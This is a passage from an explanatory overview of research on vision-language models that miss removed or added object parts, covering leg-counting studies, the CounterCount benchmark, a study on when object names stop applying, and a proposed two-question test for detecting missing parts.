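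The researchers also measured the average difference in a late layer's activity between edited and original pictures, then added it to the activity for every picture. At the strongest setting, correct "not visible" answers rose from 28% to 65%, but false ones on the originals rose from 3% to 22%, so much of the gain came from making the model more likely to deny that any part was there. A prompt that called the model a careful visual inspector and told it to think step by step had a similar but smaller effect. With that prompt, the model detected 46% of the absences and wrongly denied 7.5% of the parts that were present.

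### Counting the legs of altered animals

Counting questions can show why a model answers wrongly. If a model answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has, it may have miscounted. But if nearly all its wrong answers on such images are "four", it is probably giving the number of legs dogs usually have.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, counted the legs correctly 2.1% of the time and gave the usual number 94% of the time. They made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures. In the paper's appendix, two models from later in 2025 did little better, with 4.8% for GPT-5 and 2.6% for Grok 4. Small models trained to point at things in a picture did far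 better, with 74% for Moondream-2B and 46% for Molmo-7B, so training can reduce the problem.

The appendix also describes an experiment like the one on Qwen3-VL-8B, with a small model called LLaVA-OneVision. A linear classifier using the output of the model's image encoder told four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy. The complete model was right 50% of the time, which is chance, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. But an image generator had added the fifth leg, so this classifier too may have relied partly on traces of the edit.

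*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested both missing and extra parts with 554 pairs of generated pictures, one normal and one altered. The altered pictures included a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg. People chose the right number of parts from four options for 97.5% of the altered pictures. The 16 models tested averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, with 96.9%, but reached only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the altered pictures, with 64.6%.

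Missing parts were much harder than added ones. The models gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36% of pictures with parts added. A forecast based on tests with added parts would therefore underestimate the errors when parts are missing.

The two studies used different pictures, so the rise from 2% in the first to about 50% in the second doesn't measure progress. Vo and colleagues added a single leg, while many of the changes in *CounterCount* are more obvious, such as a giraffe with five heads. Accuracy also depends on the type of question. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 was right for 58% of edited pictures when asked whether something was present, but for only 15% when asked to count. On the original pictures, it scored above 90% for both types of question.

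Two findings suggest that recognising the object helps cause the error. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results stayed almost the same, so the name in the question wasn't causing the error. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. The effect is small, perhaps because a leg or a feather can reveal the animal. Warning the models that some pictures were altered also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason at length raised it by 3.8. None of these changes came close to bringing the models up to human accuracy.

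### When a name stops applying

If a chair loses its legs, then its back, then its seat, people will eventually stop calling it a chair. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, compared when people and models stop using an object's name as it loses parts. They used 90 generated objects, a third of them familiar, a third hybrids such as a boar combined with a toaster, and a third entirely invented. Even the familiar objects got made-up names, so a chair became a "blomwich". An image generator then erased the parts one after another, in about 16 steps on average, leaving the most important parts until last.

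Thirty people and five models viewed the original beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. By the tenth removal, people's average rating had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"). The models' ratings also fell, but later. Most were still between 4 ("neutral") and 6 ("agree") at the tenth removal, and they dropped to between 1 and 2 at the strongest levels.

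Across all types of alteration, people's final ratings were about two points lower for invented objects than for familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly differed between the two. The gap in people's ratings makes sense if they know what a chair is for and can tell that a damaged one is still a chair, but know an invented object only by its looks.

The models' high ratings may partly reflect a tendency to agree. When the researchers gave one of them, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it rated 30% of them 6. The researchers also checked 100 edits, covering several kinds of alteration, and found 18 faulty, for example because the generator removed one part and added another. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed.

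### Asking about the object and the part

If a model still gives an object the same label after a part is removed, it may have detected that the part is missing and recognised the object from what remains, or the missing part may have no effect on its answers at all. Tür and colleagues asked only about names, and Luo and colleagues asked only about parts, so neither study shows how often a model both names the object correctly and detects the missing part in the same picture.

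To distinguish errors about the object from errors about the part, a tester has to ask the model both what the object is and whether the part is there. For example, a tester could remove the handlebar from 200 photographs of bicycles and ask both questions about each one.

| Invented counts | "Handlebar not visible" | "Handlebar visible" |
|---|---|---|
| **Object named correctly** | 85 | 105 |
| **Object named wrongly** | 7 | 3 |

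The model names 190 of the 200 objects correctly, so a forecast that removing the handlebar seldom changes the label would be very accurate. But in 105 of those 190 pictures, the model reports a handlebar that isn't there. Someone using it to find incomplete bicycles would get the wrong answer 54% of the time.

The tester should ask the two questions in separate requests, because a model that has just written "bicycle" may be more likely to report a handlebar that is not there. They should also ask about the handlebar in the original images, and about a part that is still present in the edited copies, such as the saddle. If the model also answers that the saddle is missing, it is probably reacting to the edit. Before asking any questions, the tester should confirm that the edit removed the handlebar.

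If the model gives probabilities, the tester can measure how strongly its answer responds to the absence of part $A$:

$$a_A(x) = P(\text{not visible} \mid x^{\setminus A}) - P(\text{not visible} \mid x).$$

The difference between the probability that a model answers that a part is missing when it has been removed and when it is present measures how much the removal changes the answer. The part effect is the corresponding measure for the label. The difference is 1 for a model that always detects the absence and never answers that a present part is missing, and 0 for a model whose answer does not depend on the removal. For Qwen3-VL-8B answering without reasoning, the average probabilities were 0.42 with the part removed and 0.09 with it present, a difference of 0.33.

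The two measures may require opposite predictions. If a bicycle's handlebar is missing, the label doesn't change, because the frame and wheels are enough to identify the bicycle. But the frame and wheels may also lead the model to assume the handlebar is there. If so, models could most often miss the absence of parts whose removal never changes the label. The blurring experiment weakly supports this idea. A direct test would measure both quantities for many parts of the same objects and check whether parts with a small part effect also tend to have a small $a_A$.
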